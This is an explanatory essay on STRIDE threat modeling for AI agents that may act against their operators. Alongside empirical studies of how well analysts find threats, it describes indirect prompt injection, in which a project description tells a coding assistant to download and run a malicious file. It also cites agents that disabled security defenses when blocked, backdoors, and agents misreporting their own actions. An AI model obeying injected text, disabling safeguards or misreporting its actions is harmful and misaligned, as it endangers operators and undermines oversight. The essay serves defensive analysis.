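# Data flow threat modeling for AI agents that may themselves be adversaries

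## How threats are read off a data flow diagram, and what is assumed about each box

Threat modeling means examining a computer system's design for ways someone could abuse it, preferably before it is built. The best-known method starts from a diagram of how data moves through the system and a checklist of six threat types whose initials spell STRIDE. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) set out the checklist in *The threats to our products*, a memo to Microsoft's product teams. Microsoft adopted STRIDE in 2002 and made it part of its process for every product with significant security or privacy risks. Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018) reviewed twelve methods in *Threat Modeling* and called STRIDE the most mature.

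The method was designed for ordinary software, which does what its code specifies. Many organizations now run systems that include an AI model that chooses its own actions. Such a model may act against the people who operate it, either because text from an outsider steers it or because training left it with bad goals. Whether analysts can find these threats with the diagram and the checklist depends on what they assume about each box.

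### The diagram and the six threat types

A data flow diagram contains four kinds of element. External entities, drawn as rectangles, are the people, web sites and other systems that send data in or take data out. Processes, drawn as circles, are running programs. Data stores, drawn as pairs of parallel lines, hold data at rest, such as in files or databases. Data flows, drawn as arrows, carry data between the other three. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, which Shostack wrote while he ran the company's threat modeling, defines an external entity as "Things outside your control" and a process as "Code". The team therefore puts whatever it cannot control at the edge of the diagram and assumes it controls the processes in the middle.

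Security teams add a fifth mark, a dotted line called the trust boundary. Shostack draws it wherever the two sides operate at different privilege levels. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and two other Microsoft security staff, describes it as the border between trusted and untrusted elements and calls it perhaps the most subjective of the symbols. Trust boundaries typically run between the public internet and a private network, or between two virtual machines.

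Diagrams at Microsoft usually had between 10 and 150 elements. Shostack says the notation was chosen because it is easy to understand and because a great many attacks on software involve data flowing through the system. Choosing it for the second reason means assuming that threats will arrive through data flows, which the diagram shows as arrows.

Hernan and colleagues use the example of an invented company whose salespeople send accounting files from their laptops to a collection process on a server. The server analyzes the files and writes the results to a database. The table below lists the six STRIDE threat types, the security property each violates, and an example from that system.

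| Threat type | Property violated | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | A rival poses as the company's server and collects the sales files |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without permission | Someone adds a false machine to the list of sales systems |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | A salesperson overwrites earlier figures and disowns the change |
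| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing data to someone with no right to it | An eavesdropper reads the files on their way to the server |
| Denial of service | Availability | Making a resource unusable | An attacker blocks the server on the last day of the quarter |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining rights one should not have | An attacker gets the collection process to run the attacker's own code |

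### From the drawing to a list of threats

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen taught the technique to 57 computer science students at KU Leuven in Belgium and measured how well the students did. The paper divides the work into four steps.

First, the analysts draw the diagram and write down their security assumptions. Most of the Leuven students had to assume that the system had no login or permission checks, kept no logs and sent everything unencrypted. Analysts later use assumptions like these to shorten the list of threats. For example, if nothing is encrypted, they discard every threat about weaknesses in encryption protocols.

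In the second step the analysts look up each element in a table, which tells them what types of threat to consider. The Leuven version is the same as the one Hernan and colleagues print:

| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | X | | X | | | |
| Data flow | | X | | X | X | |
| Data store | | X | | X | X | |
| Process | X | X | X | X | X | X |

According to Shostack, the crosses come from an unpublished analysis of known vulnerabilities by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, and they record the threats that Microsoft tended to see against each type of element. He adds that analysts should also consider repudiation for data stores that hold logs, since an attacker may want to delete the record. He makes "no claim of universal applicability", because the table reflects the issues for which Microsoft issues updates, and other organizations might extend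 or replace it. One of his suggested additions is information disclosure *by* an external entity, to cover some privacy problems. The existing crosses instead mark things that somebody does *to* an element, with the partial exception of repudiation, where the user at the edge of the diagram may be the one lying.

In the third step, threat elicitation proper, the analysts consult a threat tree for each cross. A threat tree is a branching list that starts from a general threat, such as tampering with a data flow, and ends in leaves that each suggest a concrete attack. The Leuven students used the 12 trees in *The Security Development Lifecycle*, a 2006 book by Howard and Steve Lipner. One tree can refer to another, as the tree for tampering with a data flow refers to the tree for spoofing.

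Hernan and colleagues give an example of how a leaf can help analysts find a threat they missed. They had already gone through the sales system element by element when they turned to the tree for tampering with a flow. Its first question is whether the flow carries timestamps or counters, so that nobody can send a valid message twice. Their analysis had not considered such replay attacks. A salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could submit the same sales twice and look twice as good. Replay is an old attack, but Hernan and colleagues point out that even experienced people overlook it without a prompt. They add that a company can put new attacks into its trees as it learns of them, so that the trees become a sort of institutional memory. If nobody has put a kind of attack into a tree, the analysts have to think of it unaided.

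In the fourth step, the analysts document what they found. STRIDE prescribes no format. The Leuven students wrote misuse cases, which are structured descriptions of an abuse that include a section on how to prevent or detect it. Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, calls for each entry to describe the threat actor, the preconditions, what the actor does, and the consequences for assets and users.

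The lookup by element is called STRIDE-per-element. In a variant, STRIDE-per-interaction, analysts take a flow together with its sender and receiver and ask what could go wrong in that exchange. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) explains that both exist because checking all six threat types against every element takes too long. Looking at exchanges also partly addresses a concern that Hernan and colleagues raise about their own method: threats often appear only when subsystems are joined, and nobody can yet show that parts that resist spoofing individually still resist it in combination.

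Even the shortened lookup produces a lot of work. One of the smaller Leuven diagrams had two processes, one data store, one external entity and six data flows. The table gives 12 crosses for the processes, 3 for the store, 2 for the entity and 18 for the flows, 35 in all, and each cross opens a tree with several leaves. Howard and Lipner therefore recommend *reduction*, in which analysts may treat two or more elements of the same type as one, since the analysis of the first applies to the others. Full reduction of this diagram leaves one element of each type and 14 crosses. Hernan and colleagues are stricter, and would merge similar elements only if the same technology implements them and the same trust boundary encloses them.

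Reduction is harmless when similar elements fail in the same way and independently of each other, but it is riskier with AI models. Under the looser rule, a language model and a file converter could share one analysis because both are processes. Even the stricter rule would merge two copies of the same model into a single circle, and the diagram would then no longer show any threat that involves the copies working together.

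### The trusted-code assumption

The table, the trees and the definitions all rest on the assumption that a process follows its specification until some other party subverts it, though no Microsoft text states this as a rule. In the analysis, the process is a possible victim until then, and its subversion is the end point of a threat.

The clearest evidence is the sixth threat type, elevation of privilege. Kohnfelder and Garg say that an attacker who has penetrated all the defenses becomes "part of the trusted system itself and can do anything", but they don't describe what the attacker might do next. Hernan and colleagues go slightly further, noting that an attacker who gets the collection process to run foreign code can then spoof, tamper or deny service, but they advise readers not to get too caught up in tracking down the follow-up consequences. This is sensible advice for ordinary software,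 because the useful fix is to prevent the takeover, and a list of everything a captured program might do would be long and much the same every time. But an operator who suspects the program itself needs that list.

Hostile programs appear in these texts as impostors. The Leuven definition of spoofing covers a rogue "person or program" that impersonates a legitimate one, and Hernan and colleagues imagine a process that pretends to be the collection process and gathers the sales data. The genuine collection process stays honest throughout. Their treatment of repudiation is similar. They list the collection process as vulnerable to repudiation, which they explain is about lying, but the liar in their example is whoever submits revised figures and then denies having done so.

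STRIDE takes account of insiders. The Leuven students were told to consider threats from insiders, such as legitimate users, as well as from outsiders, such as a competitor. Hernan and colleagues note that an attacker may have legitimate access to the database because their job requires it. But these insiders are people who act on the boxes from outside.

Microsoft's texts qualify the assumption in several places. The 1999 memo has a closing part, headed "Beyond the basic threats", on dangers that software alone cannot fully address. One is the rogue administrator, against whom Kohnfelder and Garg admit a product can do very little. Another is *trust abuse*, in which software from a trusted source violates the user's privacy requirements, intentionally or not, for instance by sending the user's profile back to the vendor without asking. Kohnfelder and Garg had therefore identified trusted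 code that acts against its user, but they put it outside the six types. They treated it as a matter for policies and procedures, and for a written rationale when a product does not deal with it.

Hernan and colleagues consider whether a data flow that lies entirely inside a trust boundary needs attention. They say a hardcore theorist would not worry about processes inside the boundary, since they are trusted by definition, while a hardcore practitioner would answer that anything can fail. They sympathize with both and conclude that the exposed flows deserve more effort but the inner one still deserves some. Their reasons for worrying about the inner flow are that the modeler may have drawn the boundary in the wrong place (the database might sit on another machine) or that circumstances may change. They do not list the possibility that the process connected to the database might itself be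 an adversary.

Microsoft's current guidance goes furthest, telling teams to challenge their own security assumptions, such as that open-source dependencies contain no malicious code or that all authenticated users have benign intent. It recommends designing as though some defenses have already failed, and it warns that STRIDE may miss design flaws that teams can find only by thinking like an attacker.

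The trusted-code assumption is therefore a default, and in the first step an analyst can state it and then reject it. The difficulty comes in the third step, because the standard catalogue covers threats against elements, not threats from an element that has itself turned hostile. One workaround is to redraw the suspect process as an external entity. Hernan and colleagues do this with the salespeople's laptops, because an attacker at the far end could do anything. The table then lists only spoofing and repudiation for the redrawn box, so the analyst has to do the rest of the analysis on the flows and processes it touches.

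This default has carried over into work on AI. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) builds on a STRIDE-per-element analysis of a healthcare system that contains a language model. The analysts marked off eight zones, one of them for interaction with the model. They treated flows between zones as potential attack paths and assumed that flows within a zone were secure "due to mutual trust", which includes flows between the model and anything else in its zone.

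### Agents, and two ways for a model to turn hostile

An agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines it more fully as an autonomous system, built on a language model, that perceives inputs from its environment, keeps state from one turn to the next, forms and executes plans, and changes its environment by calling tools or messaging other agents. In a data flow diagram, the model and the tools are circles, the memory is a data store, and arrows show user requests, retrieved documents and tool results going into the model and its commands coming out.

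A *hijacked* model acts against its operators because someone else's input steers it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives a simple example. A user asks a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands to find popular software projects and set one up. An attacker has put a sentence in one project's description telling the AI to download and execute a malicious file. The assistant reads the description, treats the sentence as an instruction, and runs the file. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

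Every stage of the attack appears on the diagram. The attacker is an external entity, the poisoned description travels along a data flow across a trust boundary, and the model passes a command along another flow to the tool that executes it. Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 memo describes a similar threat, listing the execution of untrusted data as code inside a trusted process as one sign of elevation of privilege. An analyst who knows that language models confuse data with instructions can find the threat at the arrow into the model and put a control there.

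Researchers who design defenses against such attacks disagree about how far to trust the model itself. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) trusts the model, its configuration and the user's messages, and treats data that tools fetch from untrusted sources as the threat. It notes that a model can misread the user's intentions even when all the data is trustworthy, with similar consequences. *Trident* (2026) trusts none of the language models in its architecture and relies on a separate monitor to enforce policy, but it assumes that the tools execute according to their specification. Dehghantanha takes a position in between, placing the model's weights in the trusted computing base, the components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system, but treating its outputs as those of an "untrusted code generator" that need validation before anything executes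 them.

The adversary in this literature is still someone other than the model, and calling a model untrusted usually means that others can fool it. In *Trident*, the adversary plants text in emails, web pages and files but cannot touch the model's weights. Dehghantanha lists five classes of adversary, none of which is the model: the outside attacker, the provider of malicious content, the supply-chain attacker, the insider or developer, and whoever has taken over a service the agent relies on.

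A *misaligned* model acts against its operators because of aims or habits it acquired in training, with no outside attacker. Chu calls this the *agentic insider threat* and defines it as alignment failure, in which an agent acts contrary to human intent because a misspecified goal emerged during training. The survey gives the attacker's position for other attacks, but for this one it lists "None (emergent from training)". Chu compares such an agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organization's goals, and who passes the security audits and does valuable work until a situation arises that the audits didn't cover.

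Chu also concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat. This is true only because the definition includes passing those evaluations. A model that also misbehaves during testing is still misaligned, but its operators find out before deploying it.

The definition has a second weak spot. Chu also includes dormant backdoors under the same heading. These are behaviors that someone plants in a model during training and that a trigger later sets off. They enter through poisoned training data or a doctored copy of the model, so an analyst who extends the diagram back to cover training can draw that route as an arrow. Because someone planted them, they belong with hijacking under the distinction used here, though a diagram of the deployed system alone would not show them. Chu's other subtype, gradual drift as an agent accumulates experience, is harder to classify.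 The experience collects in memory, which is an ordinary data store, but no single message causes the harm.

Other papers use "insider" more loosely. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) applies it to any compromised or misdirected agent that operates under valid credentials, including a hijacked model. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) classifies threats by location, so agents that violate policy, intentionally or not, are internal threats and injected instructions are external ones. It also notes that the agent under examination may be the component that reports on what it did. In STRIDE's terms, this is a repudiation threat in which the process itself denies its actions, and the remedy is a log that the agent cannot write to.

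These uses all involve legitimate access, but an AI agent doesn't fit neatly into either category that security teams use for people, insider or outsider. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, that agents combine traits of both. Agents receive broad access with granular permissions, as insiders do, but like outsiders they can act on a scale that may overwhelm the labor-intensive methods organizations use to monitor their own staff. According to the agenda, traditional frameworks tend to assume either many users with narrow rights or a few privileged people whom the organization trusts.

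Gekker and colleagues mostly consider an AI that attacks its host infrastructure at the direction of a person or another AI. They add in a note that the vast majority of the work they propose would also help if a model began to behave as an attacker with nobody directing it. They also cite research in which agents on harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities and disabled security defenses when they ran into obstacles, sometimes without any malicious instruction. Such behavior comes from how the model pursues its task rather than from injected text.

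The overlap that Gekker and colleagues describe holds for the model's outputs. A hijacked agent and a misaligned one have the same permissions and can send the same commands, so limiting what the tools accept constrains both. The two cases differ on the input side. An analyst can trace a hijacking back along the arrows to an external entity, but misalignment traces back only to the circle that represents the model's own process. An analyst filling in Microsoft's documentation template would have to name that process as the threat actor.

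## What STRIDE finds, what it misses and what it costs

In 2015, Scandariato and colleagues published the first measurement of how well STRIDE works, based on their students in Leuven. Microsoft's teams had by then used the method for more than ten years. A few later studies compare variants of STRIDE, and one from 2026 includes an application with an AI component. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary software, so it serves as a baseline. Analysts will probably miss the threats they miss in ordinary software when they examine systems that contain an AI model, even before they consider that the model might be hostile.

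### The Leuven study

The 57 final-year master's students came from three successive years of a software design course. They analyzed a digital publishing system, on which journalists prepare electronic editions of a newspaper, subscribers read them and advertisers place ads. They worked in teams of three to five from about 50 pages of documentation. Because the number of threats grows quickly with the size of the system, the instructors advised each team to analyze only part of it, such as everything that journalists and managers use, but some teams analyzed all of it. The teams started in a four-hour lab and had about ten days to finish at home.

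Scandariato and Wuyts marked the reports from the first two years independently and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. They counted a threat as correct only if it matched a leaf of one of the threat trees, applied under the stated security assumptions, and had a realistic description. To count missed threats, they decided which leaves applied to the publishing system, then counted those for which a team had given no example. One example per leaf was enough, since the course endorsed reduction. Without this rule, each team would have faced 214 threats on average.

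| | Years one and two | Year three |
|---|---|---|
| Teams (students) | 10 (41) | 4 (16) |
| Average diagram size, in elements | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Average hours per team | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Correct threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The hours are person-hours, summed across each team. The rate of 1.8 threats an hour covers only the time teams spent drawing the diagram and finding threats. Writing up the threats took about as long again, and including that time lowers the rate to 0.9.

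In the third year the teams first added login and permission checks to the system, so the researchers could test whether the results held for a more mature design. Precision and recall changed little. The teams were much slower, perhaps because their diagrams were three times as large, but the difference in speed was not statistically significant. Only one expert marked these reports, and Scandariato and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from four teams.

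Teams varied widely around the averages for the first two years. About 60 leaves applied to each team's analysis. The best team found 53 threats and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52. The second-best team found 38, and nobody else found more than 22. On these counts the median team's recall was about 0.26, and without the best team the average would drop from 0.36 to 0.29. The best team had chosen the smallest diagram, with seven elements. It also reported the most incorrect threats (15), but its precision was close to average because it reported so many more threats in total.

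Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats, and neither did teams with larger diagrams. Ten teams are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the data give no reason to expect that doubling the hours would double the findings. Teams that rated threat elicitation as harder did find more correct threats (a rank correlation of 0.81), and Scandariato and colleagues suggest that these teams had understood how hard the task was. Most students found the method manageable and did not realize how much they had missed.

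The teams did worst on denial of service, where they missed almost three threats for each one they found. The researchers saw no particular threats that everyone forgot. Their impression was that the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the students. The trees have 20 leaves for denial of service and 16 for information disclosure. For repudiation, the teams reported about as many incorrect threats as correct ones, and many were too vague to assess. This suggests that teams may also struggle to identify repudiation threats from agents, which may misreport their own actions.

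Even so, the analysis improved the students' designs. In the third year, the teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Before, every team neglected authentication, although the instructors had asked for it, and none planned for the case where a permission check fails. Afterwards, they wanted the system and its customers to prove their identities to each other, and they set time limits on sessions. Some also asked for encryption of stored data in case an insider got around the permission checks. The researchers call these observations preliminary. The students had also had more practice by then, so STRIDE may not account for all of the improvement.

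### What a recall of 0.36 measures

The reference list behind this figure consists of leaves from Howard and Lipner's threat trees, so a threat absent from the trees could not count as missed, however serious it was. A threat also had to match a leaf to count as correct. Read literally, that rule would have counted a valid threat from outside the trees as an error.

Suppose a team had written that the publishing platform might quietly alter articles of its own accord. The trees cover only what others do to a process, so the markers would have had no leaf to match this threat with. Including it would have lowered the team's precision, while leaving it out would have carried no penalty.

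Scandariato and colleagues used the rule to make the marking objective and repeatable, and it suits their question of how thoroughly newcomers work through a known list. But a recall of 0.36 does not mean that the students found 36% of everything that could go wrong with the publishing system, still less that analysts would find 36% of the ways a misaligned model could cause harm. If researchers extended the trees to cover hostile models, they would have to measure recall again.

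If the students in the study missed so much because the trees had too many leaves, each new branch for AI models may draw some attention away from the old ones.

### Element by element or exchange by exchange

Shostack writes in his textbook on threat modeling that STRIDE-per-interaction leads to the same number of threats as STRIDE-per-element. *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (Tuma, 2021) includes an experiment, which Tuma and Scandariato first published in 2018, that tested this claim with 110 master's students in 27 teams. The teams analyzed a home monitoring system in which sensors report to a gateway in the house, which reports to a cloud service. Fourteen teams applied STRIDE to each element in their diagrams, and 13 applied it to each interaction.

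Tuma built a separate reference list for each team from the team's own diagram and assumptions, rather than scoring the teams against the leaves of a catalogue. This ties recall more closely to the actual system, but each list still contains only the threats that one expert thought of.

*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison on the same home monitoring system with 45 master's students in Amsterdam, who worked mostly in pairs and had about two hours instead of four.

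| | Original, per element | Original, per interaction | Replication, per element | Replication, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per team | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.49 | Not measured | Not measured |

The per-element teams did better in the original experiment, but recall was the only overall measure on which the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Tuma's two possible explanations are that the per-interaction teams tended to draw larger diagrams and that their instructions were more complicated to navigate.

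In the replication, the per-interaction teams did better instead. Mbaka and Tuma conclude that these teams had better productivity and precision, but their statistics don't support this because neither difference was significant. They also tested whether the two variants were equivalent to within half a threat an hour, and could not show that they were. Much of the productivity gap comes from one pair, who reported 10 correct threats and 30 incorrect ones in 55 minutes. Without that pair, the per-interaction average falls from 3.57 correct threats an hour to about 2.8. One team in each group found no correct threats.

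Mbaka and Tuma did not count missed threats, so their replication did not test the original study's one significant result. A security team choosing between the variants has slight evidence that per-element misses fewer threats and no good evidence about which is faster.

Where the students looked matters more for hostile models. In the original experiment, both groups concentrated on the edge of the system and on the flows that cross a trust boundary. They were more likely to be right about those flows and more likely to be wrong about processes and data stores. Most teams also found more outsider threats than insider threats, and Tuma notes that the insider threats they reported were very often unrealistic. A misaligned model is a process with legitimate access, usually well inside the boundary, so it sits where these students were weakest. Their insiders were people, though, and a team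 that knows it is dealing with an AI model may look more closely at the middle of the diagram.

### Looking for the serious threats first

Both variants rank threats only at the end, so analysts spend time on threats they later discard as minor. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) tested an alternative called eSTRIDE, in which analysts consider risk first. They list the system's assets and decide how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each one matter. Then they follow only the important assets through the diagram, from source to destination, and skip threat types that could not harm a high-priority property. For example, if only the integrity of a truck's software update matters, they can ignore information disclosure and denial of service along its path.

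In the first test, at a large maker of trucks and buses, a team of three used STRIDE and a team of four used eSTRIDE to analyze a system for updating a truck's control units from a mobile app. The longer journal version, *Finding security threats that matter* (2021), adds a second company, which develops and tests autonomous driving systems. Each method had a team of three there.

| | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, risk-first | Second company, STRIDE | Second company, risk-first |
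|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| High-priority threats among them | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Time taken | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |

The risk-first teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE teams, but no sooner. At the truck maker, they found all four serious threats that the STRIDE team had found, plus four more. At the second company, the risk-first team missed two serious threats that the STRIDE team had caught, so skipping parts of the diagram can leave serious threats undetected.

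Each company had one team per method, so the result could also reflect who was on which team. Tuma and colleagues name team dynamics as the most important confounding factor. They also acknowledge a risk of confirmation bias. Some of them invented eSTRIDE, and Tuma marked the threats and assigned the priorities, though she discussed the doubtful cases with experts from the companies. The results pointed in the same direction at two quite different companies, which is encouraging.

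The STRIDE team's precision at the truck maker depended heavily on how the researchers scored vague threats. The team reported 15 threats that were too vague to judge, such as "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." In 2019 Tuma and colleagues excluded these 15, which gave the team a precision of 1. In the journal version they counted them as errors, and the precision fell to 0.4.

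Nobody drew up a reference list of threats for these two systems, so recall can't be calculated, but comparing the teams' findings gives an upper limit. At the truck maker, the two teams found 19 different correct threats between them, including 6 that both teams found. At the second company, the two teams found 58, including 14 that both found. No team found more than 69% of its company's combined total, so recall was at most 69%, and lower if there were threats that both teams missed.

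The risk-first approach could help or hurt when a system includes an AI model. Analysts who start from the most valuable assets and ask what can reach them may get to the model quickly. But the method saves effort partly by letting analysts skip what they assume is safe. The risk-first team at the truck maker discussed which parts of the system it could leave out as trusted. If a team leaves out the model, it has even less reason to reconsider that choice under eSTRIDE than under STRIDE.

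### Students, small samples and the cost per person

Most of these figures come from students, few of whom had much background in security. Scandariato and colleagues argue that students have performed comparably to professionals in some other studies, and that master's students working on a project behave more realistically than beginners in a classroom. They also argue that students suit exploratory research, and describe their study as a first look at a technique that hadn't been measured. But the comparisons with professionals they cite involved choosing software requirements and estimating lead times, neither of which requires thinking like an attacker.

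The two companies provide more direct evidence. Participants at the second company were working developers and team leaders, and nearly all were security novices. Their precision was 0.8 with STRIDE and 0.7 with the risk-first method, close to that of the Leuven students. Tuma and colleagues note that the threats they found were also spread over the six types much as students' threats were. At the truck maker, most participants had security training or considered themselves experts. They found fewer threats, but a larger share were serious, whichever method they used. The student figures may therefore be a fair guide to how developers without security training would perform, but a worse one for specialists. Even at the truck maker, five of the seven participants had never attended a threat analysis session before, so we can learn little from these studies about people who do this work routinely.

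The samples are also small, with 14 teams at Leuven and 4 in industry. Tuma and colleagues say they chose a smaller sample so they could watch professionals closely under realistic conditions. That is reasonable for learning how teams work, but it makes the averages less reliable.

The time it takes to find a correct threat varies less between studies than it appears to. Tuma contrasts the 4.35 correct threats an hour in the variant experiment with the 1.8 at Leuven and points out that the two studies used different versions of STRIDE. They also counted hours differently. The Leuven teams added up the hours of every member, whereas the variant experiment measured how long a team of about four spent in the lab. Dividing 4.35 by the number of people gives about 1.1 correct threats per person per hour. The same calculation gives 1.3 and 1.8 for the two groups in the replication, 0.7 to 1 at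 the truck maker and 1.9 at the second company. Including the third year at Leuven, every group found between 0.5 and 2 correct threats per person per hour.

At that rate, a thorough analysis takes a long time. Scandariato and colleagues estimate that one analyst who checked every element without reduction would need up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram from the first two years and up to 26 days for the largest, which had 26 elements.

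### A test against known flaws

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on a catalogue or an expert for the reference list. It uses the known vulnerabilities in two applications that their developers made insecure on purpose, as practice targets for security testers. One runs on Microsoft's cloud platform and has 7 known vulnerabilities. The other is an imitation bank with 63, 10 of them in its AI customer support. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of both to the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, a program that generates STRIDE threats from a fixed library. For each vulnerability, an expert then checked whether at least one generated threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

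The tool covered 39 of the 70 vulnerabilities, or 56%. In the bank application it covered all the flaws in session management and in the code that runs in the user's browser, but none of the 10 in the AI customer support. The tool works through its whole library every time, so these 10 misses didn't come from fatigue or overload, which apparently affected the Leuven students. The misses point to a gap in the library, and a diligent analyst who relied on the same library would have missed the same flaws.

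Adamov and colleagues also tested their own tool, which uses a language model and lists of AI-specific threats. Its best results covered 65 of the 70 flaws, including all 10 AI flaws. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the bank results combined two runs in which the tool received extra project documentation. With the diagram alone, it covered 46 of the bank's 63 flaws, while Microsoft's tool covered 35. The researchers did not measure precision for either tool, and the expert still had to judge whether a threat and a vulnerability matched.

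Because the reference list exists independently of STRIDE, a threat missing from the catalogue can count as missed. But the list contains only weaknesses that developers planted for an attacker to exploit. A flaw in the AI customer support can therefore represent a way to hijack the model, but the list has no equivalent for a hostile model that misbehaves without an attacker. To measure recall for that case, researchers would need a test system with a known list of the harms the model itself could cause.

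## Whether different analysts find the same threats

If two teams analyze the same system and list different threats, an organization's picture of its risks depends on which team it asked. The Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University, studied this in 2015 and 2016. Its researchers had more than 250 people apply three threat modeling methods to the same two test systems. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes the design. The participants included newcomers to software and security, practitioners returning to study, and working professionals. The test systems were an aircraft maintenance application and a drone. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned another method and applied it to the other system.

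### A checklist, a deck of cards and an invented attacker

One of the three methods was a "lightweight" variant of STRIDE that the researchers took from the Ford Motor Company, so their results may not apply exactly to Microsoft's full procedure.

Researchers at the University of Washington developed the second method, Security Cards, to move people away from checklists. It uses a physical deck of cards that covers four dimensions of a threat: the human impact, and the adversary's motivations, resources and methods. Participants read both sides of at least one card from each dimension. The team then sorts the cards, one dimension at a time, by how relevant and risky each seems for their system. At this stage they are supposed to keep ideas that look unlikely or illogical.

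The third method, Persona non Grata, comes from DePaul University. It borrows from interface design, where teams describe imaginary users in detail so that they design for somebody in particular. A persona non grata is an imaginary user who behaves in unwanted ways. The team writes down this person's motives, the goals that follow from them, the person's skills and access, and the misuse cases by which the person could reach those goals.

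Mead's example is Mike, a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a town. The town later rejected his job application, and he wants revenge on the town and his former employer. He aims to spill raw sewage into parks and rivers while making the spills look like malfunctions. He knows the control computers and the radio protocols. In his misuse cases, he steals a control computer and a radio, builds a fake control station, disables the alarms at the pumping stations and orders the pumps to release sewage. Mead based Mike on Vitek Boden, whom an Australian court convicted of doing this in Maroochy Shire in 2000.

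### What the teams reported

The researchers compared the teams' findings with the threat types that professionals had identified. The table combines Mead's results with those in *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*, a 2018 blog post from the Software Engineering Institute.

| | STRIDE | Security Cards | Persona non Grata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 13 | 23 | 17 |
| Variation between teams | Great | Substantial | Least |
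| Range of threat types found | In between | Widest, almost all types | Narrowest |
| False positives | Few | Many | Few |

The threats a team reported using STRIDE seemed to depend more on its members' background and experience than on the method. Mead (2021) later called STRIDE "prone to different results based on implementer" in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning*. This weakness is surprising because STRIDE is a checklist, which should make people look at the same things.

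No method led its teams to report a majority of the valid threats. The 23 Security Cards teams together found almost every threat type, but each team found far fewer. Security Cards may have covered a wider range of types than STRIDE partly because it had 23 teams and STRIDE had 13. If each team has a one-in-ten chance of noticing an obscure threat type, the chance that at least one team reports it is 75% with 13 teams and 91% with 23.

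Mead's slides describe the threat types outside the professionals' list as possibly false positives "or just unusual". The Institute's blog post omits the second possibility and reports that Security Cards produced many false positives. If a team had suspected the drone's own software of deceiving its operators, that threat could have been counted as a false positive, and the count would not show whether the idea was foolish or just missing from the professionals' list.

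Other staff at the Institute turned the findings into a yes-or-no rating. In *Threat Modeling for Cyber-Physical System-of-Systems*, Shevchenko, Frye and Woody (2018) say that Persona non Grata gives consistent results and that STRIDE and Security Cards do not. They warn that consistency may depend on the analysts' knowledge. Their rating deserves some caution because they also rate a hybrid method as consistent, even though they call the only study of it inconclusive.

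The Institute designed that hybrid to try to get both range and consistency. The team uses the cards to generate many ideas, describes the personas who could carry them out, and then discards attacks without a likely attacker or a realistic route. The researchers tried it on one of their test scenarios and then on a medium-sized real project, whose managers had it tailored to their interests. Mead reports that they can't draw general conclusions from the project.

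### Agreement on existence, validity and severity

Analysts can agree in three ways. They may separately draw up the same list of threats, agree on which entries in someone else's list are valid, or agree on how severe the listed threats are. The Institute's study concerns agreement on which threats exist, where the evidence is worst.

The two company trials by Tuma and colleagues point the same way. Of all the correct threats that the two teams found between them, only 32% appeared on both lists at the truck maker and 24% at the second company. The teams in each pair used different methods, which probably reduced the overlap, but low recall alone would produce figures like these. If each of two teams finds any given threat with probability *p*, independently of the other, then the expected overlap is about

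*p*² / (2*p* − *p*²) = *p* / (2 − *p*).

With the Leuven students' recall of 0.36, the formula gives an overlap of 22%. Real teams' findings should overlap somewhat more than the formula predicts, because some threats are easier to see than others.

Agreement on whether a reported threat is valid is much higher. When Scandariato and colleagues marked the Leuven reports, the two assessors disagreed on fewer than 4% of 260 threats, or at most ten. Some agreement was likely by chance because most of the threats were correct. However, two assessors who each accepted 81% of the threats at random would agree only about 69% of the time, far below the observed rate of over 96%. The assessors also had the threat trees as a firm standard to judge against. The teams that wrote the reports, however, had found widely differing numbers of threats.

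The best evidence on whether analysts agree about severity comes from a study of AI agents. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analyzed Google's Agent Payments Protocol, under which AI shopping agents buy things for their users, and catalogued 48 threats. One person scored the severity of all 48, and eight other people from universities and industry then scored a sample of 25. Each of the eight scored 15 threats, five of which went to the whole group and ten only to their half of it.

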